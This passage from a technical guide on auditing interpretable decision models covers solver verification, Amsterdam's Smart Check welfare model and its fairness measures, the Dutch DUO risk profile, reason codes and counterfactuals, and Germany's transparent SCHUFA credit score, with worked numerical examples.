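The ordinary EBM was readable but broke every rule. In the fully constrained EBM, every effect went in the right direction, so an auditor checking them one at a time would have approved it. Yet the solver found a site with groundwater at 5.003 metres where the model gave a 50.3 per cent chance of spreading, because the contributions of the other inputs outweighed the effect of deep groundwater.

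Any model that meets the third rule also meets the fourth, so "3 of 4" sounds better than it is. Always predicting no spreading would be right about 58 per cent of the time, so the constrained models had lost much of their value. Kumar also chose the cut-offs in the rules, and only four training sites fell in the area that the third rule covers, so when a model breaks a rule like that, the rule may be at fault.

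Readable models are not always quicker to verify. The solver needed less than a second for each rule with the ordinary XGBoost model but 22 minutes for one rule with the EBM, whose six interaction tables became about 23,400 conditions. Kumar saved time on the shaking rule by checking each part of a model separately. If no part's score falls as shaking increases, the total can't fall either. For the constrained XGBoost model, this took 0.6 seconds instead of 480. A model that fails this check may still obey the rule, because a rise in one part can offset a fall in another.

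A solver's counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, estimate the share of possible inputs for which changing a sensitive attribute would leave the decision the same. Their method works through the regions in which a tree ensemble's score is constant. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so the method gives upper and lower bounds on the share that tighten as it runs.

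On the loan card, changing months at address cannot alter the decision for 18 of the 27 profiles, or 67 per cent, but those profiles cover 75 per cent of applicants. The figures differ because the measure weights every possible input equally, however rare it is among real people. The measure also detects only direct use of an attribute. A card without age as an input would get a perfect result for age, even if months at address were a close proxy for it.

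### Whether people find errors by reading

A visible flaw in a model helps an auditor only if someone notices it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in the US estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

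The table shows how seeing the coefficients affected people's ability to correct that mistake. The effect sizes, in standard deviations (SD), are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less, by about 0.19 SD |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrected less, by about 0.34 SD |
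| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Without the warning, corrected less, by about 0.36 SD; with it, no clear difference |

People who saw a model with only two inputs predicted its output better, so they did understand it. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, which would explain why the warning helped.

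These participants were members of the public using a model, not auditors inspecting one. The researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the model. They saw the large coefficient for bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments around it. The experiments are therefore a good reason not to rely on loan officers to catch a scorecard's mistakes case by case, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a trained auditor would find a bad weight.

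There is less evidence about professionals. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues write that internal auditors and validators can assess interpretable models directly. They add that programming is not a core skill for these professionals and that their proficiency varies a lot. They do not test how well auditors do this. All seven data scientists interviewed by Wang and colleagues had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, but the loan model in that study contained no planted errors, so the study gives no detection rate.

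Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit models with planted errors. They trained eight models on data from stroke patients, including logistic regressions, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks, and made three faulty copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third contained an implausible jump. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times. It could query them but not see inside them, and it didn't know which were faulty.

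GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and nearly always listed it first. The researchers' script, which looked specifically for the three kinds of planted flaw, found all 24. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the reports that a program could check failed. Most of the failed reports described steps that were in the model but were too small to count. EBMs produced the most reports, at 22.5 per audit, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions. The planted flaws were large and the prompt named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well a language model would find a flaw that nobody had thought of.

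GPT-6 Astra also flagged 601 relationships in the faultless models as unexpected. Only 11 per cent of them held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An auditor who finds a surprising pattern in a curve should therefore test it on new data before treating it as a discovery.

Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each reported problem against the model before a person reads it. People can then focus on whether a confirmed pattern makes sense. For the loan card, the credit team could write down which of the 27 profiles it would decline before seeing the card's decisions, and then discuss every profile where the two differ. The team would probably start with the applicant who has missed two payments and still gets a loan.

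## Testing outcomes across groups: the Amsterdam welfare model

An auditor can read a model to confirm that nationality is not among its inputs, but needs its results for real applicants to find out whether it wrongly flags more people of one nationality than another. The city of Amsterdam left sensitive inputs out of Smart Check, a readable model that screened welfare applications. The city also tested the model for bias and corrected much of the bias it found, but still abandoned the model after a pilot.

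### How Smart Check worked

Smart Check was an EBM with 15 inputs, including an applicant's earlier benefits, total assets and number of addresses on file. These details come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

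The model gave each application a risk score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Caseworkers had previously done this first screening. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to repay the excess.

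### Four ways to count wrong flags

A false positive here is an applicant the model flagged although there was nothing to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures for the first version of the model. In the table, FP is the number of false positives, TP the number of correct flags, and TN the number of people the model correctly did not flag.

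| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags among all flags | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share: wrong flags among everyone | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags among people with nothing to investigate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

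The false positive share was 29 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate was 70 per cent higher. But the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants.

These figures also give the base rates, the share of each group that the city's labels counted as worth investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share labelled not worth investigating, which is 40.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 53.0 per cent for Dutch ones. The base rates are therefore 59.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47.0 per cent for Dutch ones.

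| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Nothing to investigate, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Nothing to investigate, left alone | 226 | 393 |

If p is the base rate, two equations connect the measures:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

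If two groups have the same false positive share and the same false positive rate, then by the second equation they must also have the same base rate. So when base rates differ, no model can equalise all four measures unless it has no false positives.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted every group to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. Even if it had achieved a share of 15 per cent in both groups, with the base rates above, the false positive rate (the percentage of applicants with nothing to investigate who are wrongly flagged) would still have been higher for non-Dutch applicants, at 37.2 per cent, than for Dutch applicants, at 28.3 per cent.

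This particular conflict nearly disappears when few people are worth investigating. If 8 per cent of one group and 6 per cent of the other were worth investigating, the same 15 per cent share would give false positive rates of 16.3 and 16.0 per cent.

Better predictions can narrow every gap at once, even when base rates differ. A model that made no mistakes would flag 59.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47.0 per cent of Dutch ones. The gap in the share flagged would shrink from 18 points to 13, and the other three gaps would vanish. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in arguing that, when base rates differ, reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The trade-off becomes hard to avoid when a team can only move errors from one group to another.

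### Labels and the threshold

All these figures depend on which people were labeled as worth investigating. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose lab the city consulted, warned about historic biases in such data. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that this group commits more fraud. When recorded outcomes are wrong more often for some groups than for others, the data has label bias.

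Label bias distorts the fairness test as well as the model. Suppose 50 of the 354 non-Dutch applicants in the first row of the table had nothing to investigate, but caseworkers had labelled them as if they did. Correcting those labels would raise the number of wrong flags from 177 to 227, and the false discovery rate from 33.3 to 42.8 per cent, above the Dutch figure of 39.6. Non-Dutch applicants would then do worse than Dutch applicants on the only measure where they had done better, although the model had not changed. *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (2024) reports a similar problem in two case studies, where biased data, including biased labels, hid much of the harm done by targeting errors.

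The training data also differed from the applications the model would later screen. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population.

For a rough estimate, suppose that half of the training cases were positive, that 7 per cent of live applications were worth investigating, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. Multiplying these odds by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the live population gives 0.096, or a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

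The lender in the constructed example has a different problem, because it doesn't know which of the people it declined would have defaulted. By the scorecard's estimates, about 33 per cent of them would, so about 67 per cent of refusals are false positives. To test this separately for young and old applicants, the lender would have to grant loans to a random sample of people it normally declines. If it made 300 of these loans, it should expect about 98 defaults, which would cost nearly €200,000 at €2,000 each.

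### Reweighting and the pilot

The city first ran the model, Smart Check, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that these biases often arise because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither, so the differences must have come through its other inputs.

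The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. As an invented example, suppose that 240 of 400 non-Western applicants and 260 of 600 Western applicants are worth investigating. Half of all 1,000 applicants are worth investigating, so a standard method chooses weights that make the rate 50 per cent in each group. Each of the 240 counts as 200/240 = 0.83 of a case, and each of the 260 as 300/260 = 1.15. The other applicants get weights of 1.25 if they are non-Western and 0.88 if they are Western. After reweighting, an input that only distinguishes the two groups no longer helps to predict whether an applicant is worth investigating.

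After the developers corrected the model for nationality alone, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, and other applicants.

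The pilot on real applicants ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, and these investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

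Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low and would have been easy to raise. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The developers had fitted their correction to older cases, and the new applicants may have differed from those applicants. The new pattern also resembled the caseworkers' pattern, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. The difference of 2.2 points would be smaller than the margin of error, about 3.1 points. If the rates were 30 and 36.6 per cent, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A bias report should therefore give the number of people each percentage is based on.

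The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the totals behind it. They also note that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

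### What the model's curves could have shown

Reading the model could have revealed some of these faults, but not the ones that ended the project.

| Fault | Visible in the model? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An input that is sensitive or a likely proxy | Partly, from the list of inputs | Data linking the input to the group |
| An input with an implausible effect | Yes, from its curve | Judgement of an experienced caseworker |
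| A threshold too low for live applications | Partly, from the constant b₀ | Share of live applications worth investigating |
| Subjective or biased labels | No | Second opinions on the same cases |
| More wrong flags in one group | No | Outcomes for each group |
| New applicants unlike the old ones | No | Fresh data |

The list of inputs did help people find a problem without needing statistical training. In 2021, the city presented an early design to its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives. The council objected to the use of year of birth, and the developers removed it.

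A careful reader could have suspected a problem with the threshold from the constant, b₀. An EBM's curves average zero, so b₀ is roughly the score of the average training case. It should be near 0 if half the cases are positive, but about −2.6 if 7 per cent are. Someone who knew how rarely caseworkers flagged anyone could have asked why b₀ was so high.

A reader could also have compared the curves before and after reweighting. The inputs whose effect shrank the most would be the first to check as possible proxies for nationality. However, the curves could not have shown that the correction would fail on new applicants.

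### Testing data the auditors could not see

Lighthouse Reports requested the Amsterdam model's code and documents in early 2023, and the city immediately released them along with several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a two-year effort to get such material about a system in another European city. The journalists could use the Amsterdam model to score an imaginary applicant, but they could not see how it had scored real ones because data protection law barred the city from sharing those records.

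Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists wrote the tests and sent them to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The totals showed how many decisions were correct and wrong for each group when applicants were divided in eight ways, such as by gender or Dutch citizenship. They covered the training and test data, the trial run and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting.

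An auditor cannot tell from separate totals for women and non-Western applicants how the model treated non-Western women. With only totals, the journalists also could not calculate the effect of a higher threshold without asking the city to run another test.

The method depends on trusting the city, which could have returned wrong or invented numbers. The journalists saw no sign of this, and their results largely matched the city's internal reports. But when the city reran its own analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Some test cases may therefore have been used to train the model, which would make it look more accurate than it was. The city's figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same.

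An auditor could ask for a hash of the dataset before revealing the tests, so that they can detect any later change to the data. Having an independent body hold the data and run the tests would be safer still.

### Why the city stopped, and who disagreed

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and it could not be certain of meeting that requirement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

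The city's case for the model rested partly on human checks. According to the Algorithm Register, the model only gave advice, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision. These checks could protect an applicant from a wrongful refusal, but they could not undo the harm of an investigation, which the city had set out to reduce. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but the pilot did not support that claim.

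Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that further adjustment would not help. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for that could leave a smaller group worse off. He also argued that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk. The Participation Council had objected similarly in 2022, calling the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

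Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping the project meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. This criticism is fair, but the pilot gave no clear evidence that the model was fairer or more effective than the caseworkers, so the city had little reason to keep using it on people who could be harmed.

### A simpler rule with a similar result

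The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a much simpler risk profile from 2012 to 2023. It looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, print the whole rule:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + a correction for some age records)

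A student aged 21 or 22 who lives 2 to 5 kilometres from their parents gets 65 points. A factor of 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education raises the score to 78, while a factor of 0.8 for university lowers it to 52. Scores of 60 or more counted as high risk, so only the vocational student would be in that category.

This table is easy to read and does not include ethnicity. Yet students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score in 2014, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). They made up 63 per cent of students at the lowest vocational level but only 13 per cent at university, and they more often lived near their parents. Age had the opposite effect, because the rule gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background were older on average. A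 reader might have suspected the effect of education from the table, but would have needed data to know that age did not cancel it out.

Staff then chose whom to visit, and the disparity grew. Students with a non-European background made up 22 per cent of grant recipients, 36 per cent of those in the high-risk categories and 63 per cent of those whom staff selected for a check. They were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse. This compares false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and suggests that work instructions, such as one that exempted student houses from visits, may have contributed. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the consultancy PwC put more of the blame on how staff chose students, including more checks in areas with many immigrants.

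Checking only the risk scores could also have hidden the problem. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. The rule gave 0 points to anyone whose parents' address was unknown, which was common among refugees and other migrants. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

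Both audits relied on Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which supplied totals by migration background without releasing individual records. Holstege and colleagues also tested a method for cases where no such data exist. It searches for clusters of students with unusually many high-risk scores. In the most affected cluster, 50 per cent of students had high-risk scores and an estimated 41 per cent had a non-European background, though the link to migration background still came from the statistics office. The method also grouped students by the same three characteristics that the rule used to score them, so an auditor could have found much the same cluster by reading the points table.

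In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Under EU law, a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. None of the four measures alone can establish whether a rule is lawful, and *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how closely such measures match the legal test.

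DUO also lacked evidence that different rates of misuse justified the rule. The random samples of students it checked in 2014 and 2017 were too small to show whether misuse varied with migration background. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was known by 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch, but DUO did not examine or change the risk profile in response.

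## Explaining single decisions: reason codes and the German credit score

Outcome tests compare groups, so they don't explain why a particular applicant was refused. Lenders usually explain this with reason codes, which are the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, derived from the score. Reason codes are easy to compute from an additive score, but they depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and the model doesn't determine that choice.

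### Computing the reasons for a refusal

Suppose a second applicant in the constructed example has 50 per cent utilisation, one missed payment and 8 months at the current address. The log-odds are −2.0 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.5 = −0.8, which gives a default probability of 0.310, so the lender declines the loan.

To rank the reasons, the lender computes for each characteristic

contribution = f(x) − r

where f(x) is what the card adds for the applicant's band and r is a reference value. The characteristics with the largest positive results become the reasons.

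The reference can be the best band, which is −0.4 for missed payments, so one missed payment contributes 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. If the reference is instead the average applicant, the contribution falls to 0.84, because missed payments add −0.14 on average, given the share of applicants in each band. The lender could also use the average of the people who only just got a loan, say those with a probability between 0.15 and 0.20. The table assumes that the three characteristics are independent.

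| Compared with | Missed payments | Months at address | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best band | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average applicant | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Average of those who only just pass | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.45 |

Utilisation plays a different role in each row, even though everyone involved knows the whole model. It is a reason for the refusal in the first row and irrelevant in the second. In the third it counts in the applicant's favour, because more than half of the people who only just pass have utilisation above 80 per cent.

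Switching to SHAP would still require making this choice. In an additive model without interactions, adding an input changes the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the order in which inputs are added. Its SHAP value, measured against all applicants, is therefore the figure in the second row.

The official commentary on the US Regulation B allows lenders to compare an applicant with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark, but requires neither. The choice can reverse the order of the reasons. For someone with 85 per cent utilisation, one missed payment and a recent move, utilisation is the strongest reason in a comparison with the average applicant (0.90) and the weakest in a comparison with those who only just pass (0.45).

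Comparison with people who only just pass seems closest to what a refused person is asking. Comparison with the best band produces a reason for almost any imperfection, including a level of utilisation that half of all applicants share. Comparison with the average gives results that depend on who else applies. If half of next year's applicants had utilisation under 30 per cent and only a tenth had more than 80 per cent, utilisation would contribute 0.21 for the same person on the same scorecard. The lender should therefore choose its rule before sending any letters and store the reference values with their dates, so that an auditor can recompute the reasons from the logged inputs.

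### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant which different facts would have led to a different decision. It needs no reference person, only the threshold. For the second applicant, changing one characteristic at a time gives these results:

| Change | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.130 | Approve |
| Utilisation under 30% | 0.198 | Approve |
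| 12–60 months at address | 0.214 | Decline |
| Over 60 months at address | 0.168 | Approve |

A letter based on the average applicant would list missed payments and time at address but leave out utilisation. Utilisation is the only one of the three that this person could change soon, and lowering it would be enough to change the decision. With a €5,000 limit, that would take a repayment of just over €1,000. Waiting until the first anniversary of the move would not help, although time at address is the second-strongest reason.

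Waiting would work for the applicant in the first worked example, who had also moved 8 months earlier. A year at the same address would lower that person's probability of default to 0.182, below the threshold.

The lender can truthfully write that it would have approved this person if they had lived at the address for 12 months. Promising approval in four months is riskier, because the lender may refit the card in January or lower the threshold, and the applicant may miss a payment in the meantime. It would also be misleading to suggest that four more months in the same flat make anyone a safer borrower.

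Utilisation has a similar weakness. The second applicant owes €2,500 and could get below 30 per cent by having the limit raised to €8,400, without repaying anything. The scorecard would score this the same as a repayment. Advice is most useful when the change is feasible and would leave the person better off even if the lender never saw it, as paying down an expensive debt usually would. Advising someone to turn down a job in another city to protect their score does not meet that standard.

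### A credit score that people can add up

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau whose withheld weights led to the first Court of Justice ruling on scoring, launched a readable score on 17 March 2026. It uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data attributes, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The score runs from 100 to 999, and more points mean lower risk. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and emphasises that consumers and companies now see the same number. Consumers previously received a general score that differed from the industry scores companies used.

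SCHUFA attributes the change partly to consumer behaviour. Its previous scores dated from 2016, and small loans and comparison websites have since become more common. It also argues that people want transparency and control over their data. Huertas notes, however, that commentators thought the court rulings had left SCHUFA little choice.

The table combines SCHUFA's descriptions of its criteria with the overview in Jäger's (2026) consumer guide, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*. The last column shows how an invented 22-year-old would score who has had a current account with an overdraft for four years, has never had a loan or credit card, and moved eight months ago.

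| Criterion | How the points run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None 264; settled 100, then 135 after one year and 152 after two | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Under 3 months 0; 4 years 23; 10 years 49; 20 years 69; no contract 18 | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | Under 6 months 0; 1 year 23; 5 years 59; 15 years 81; no card 24 | 24 |
| Time at current address | Under 7 months 0; from 7 months 6; 10 years 63; 20 years 94 | 6 |
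| Age of newest revolving credit line | Under 1 year 0; over 2 years, or none, 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and openings for accounts and cards, past 12 months | None 117; one 82; two 44; three or more 0 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | None or one 99; two 71; three 40; four or more 0 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | None 66; three or more 0 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of instalment loans | Up to 3 years, or no loan, 61; over 6 years 0 | 61 |
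| Instalment loan status | Open or badly settled 0; no loan 9; repaid 19 | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee | Yes 55; no 0 | 0 |
| Identity check reported | Yes 38; no 0 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | **743** |

Expatica, a website for people living abroad, puts the top class at 776 to 999, so this person is 33 points short of it.

Anyone can check some of SCHUFA's statements against the table. SCHUFA says, for instance, that it cut the weight of inquiries from 40 per cent in its bank score to around 20 per cent. In the table, the two inquiry criteria carry up to 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6 per cent.

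Some cases are harder to calculate. While a payment default is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that the default exists. A debt collector's inquiry also lowers the score for 12 months, but SCHUFA doesn't give the number of points in its explanation of the payment default criterion. Exact dates also matter. According to SCHUFA, someone who has lived at an address for one year and 30 days still gets the 6 points for seven months, and moves up a day later.

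Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*), but the answer depends on the reference point. For the 22-year-old, it could be the clean payment record, which earns 264 points, or the recent move, which accounts for 88 of the 256 missing points. Only the move helps to explain why the score isn't higher. A comparison with the average consumer might give a third answer, but that would require knowing the share of people in each band, which the points table doesn't contain.

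The table also makes counterfactuals easy to work out. If the 22-year-old gets a first credit card, the card criterion drops from 24 points to 0 and the inquiry takes off another 35, so the score falls to 684. A year later, the card earns 23 points and the inquiry no longer counts. With everything else unchanged, the score would then be 742, one point below where it started.

SCHUFA also gives general advice, such as taking out one large loan instead of several small ones. This protects the points for new loans, but if the large loan has more than six years to run, it earns none of the 61 points for remaining term. A reported identity check is worth 38 points, although it doesn't change anyone's ability to pay. Nobody can fully control inquiries from outside banking, because each shop or phone company decides whether to check a customer.

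There is little evidence of how well the new score predicts default. SCHUFA says that it is highly accurate and that tests by corporate customers confirm this, but Huertas reports the claim without an AUC or any default rates. According to SCHUFA's published figures, 83 per cent of people stayed in the same class, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". These percentages measure agreement with the old score, not accuracy. SCHUFA would have to test both scores on the same later loans to show how much simplifying the score reduced its accuracy.

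### Complaints about the criteria

If the percentages apply to all 68 million people in SCHUFA's records, more than five million dropped a class. Some of them turned to Germany's consumer advice centres, whose national federation, vzbv, analysed complaints from March to May 2026. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people describe scores that fell even though their finances and payment habits hadn't changed. The federation cautions that advisers selected especially striking cases, so the report can't be used to estimate how common such problems are, either among people seeking advice or in the population.

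One man had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts, yet scored 695. The points table partly explains this, since none of the 12 criteria measures income or savings. Someone with no credit card, no property loan and no repaid instalment loan loses 122 points for those three alone. He may still reasonably think the result absurd. The table is not enough to explain why someone's rating fell in March, because that would also require the old formula.

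Other people reported that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general information, or not at all. This is hard to excuse when a complete answer takes 12 lines and SCHUFA's free account offers a tool that explains the calculation. How much SCHUFA must explain is still in dispute. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's explanations back to the court in Dresden for a new hearing in October.

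Many complaints came from people who understood the criteria and rejected them. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. SCHUFA answers that people who have lived at an address for only a short time run into payment difficulties more often. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether a bureau should hold a move against someone who has always paid on time.

Switching banks to save on fees can lower a customer's credit score. If someone closes a ten-year-old account that was their only bank contract, and the closed account no longer counts, they lose 49 points for its age and 35 for the new account, 84 in total. vzbv acknowledges that SCHUFA has said it is working on solutions for contract switching.

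Young people have a related objection. Age is not a criterion, but a 22-year-old can hardly have had a credit card for 15 years or a bank contract for 20. If banks give no credit to minors, every 22-year-old loses more than 68 points on these two criteria alone. They can still reach the top class, particularly if they live in their childhood home. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent" and that a score can improve quickly. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports a consumer centre's view that the charge of unfairness to the young is only partly right. Judging the charge properly would require the share of older people with those ratings, and default rates by age within each class.

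In another complaint, a man disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address, the kind of data error that could get the applicant in the loan example rejected. He could have the record corrected only by paying for an official certificate of registration, and SCHUFA didn't tell him where its date had come from. With the points table, he could at least work out how many points he lost because of the error. If he had lived there for ten years and the record showed six months, he would have lost 63 points.

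### What lenders do with the score

A consumer who can recompute a score of 743 still doesn't know how a particular bank will judge it. The points table doesn't convert the score into a probability of default, and each company sets its own threshold. Banks may also consider income and spending, which SCHUFA's score leaves out.

The bank may not use the new score. According to SCHUFA, only about 25 per cent of the companies that bought its industry scores had switched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers to switch by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching, and the transition runs until the end of 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that, in the meantime, people can't tell which score a company is using or how it was calculated.

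In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that banks could also buy a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights. Business customers could get further information drawn from up to 40 data items, such as the number of a person's existing loans. IT Finanzmagazin had welcomed the new score, but its *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) accused SCHUFA of trampling on the trust it had just begun to build. It accepts that a bank must assess a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 consumer loan, but objects to the gap between that practice and the promise of full transparency. SCHUFA rejected the criticism, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

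The promise that both sides see the same number is therefore accurate for the new score, but a lender can see more than that number. A refused borrower would need to ask the bank which score it used, what its threshold was and what other data it considered. An auditor would need the same information for every case in the sample.

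## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

A refused borrower often can't tell which score a bank used, and an auditor may not be able to either. The lender's technical documentation describes loan card 1.2, but the live system may still run card 1.1 because somebody forgot to install the update. A matching hash doesn't rule this out. The auditor needs output from the live system to connect the documented card with real decisions.

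### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The answer for any applicant, real or invented | Answers to cases nobody tried; whether customers get the same answers |
| Parameters | The full rule, if the model is readable | Whether the live system uses these parameters |
| Code | How the system handles missing values, applies the threshold and trains the model | What the model does, without its parameters |
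| Training data | Whom the data cover and how staff defined default | Which of many possible models came out |
| Decision logs | What the system did to real applicants | Cases missing from the log; errors in the recorded inputs |

On their own, training data and code reveal little about the finished model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. But code can help explain a system's behaviour. Their example is Facebook, whose News Feed formula from around 2017 gave a reaction, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists didn't find until 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked the company earlier to justify that weight.

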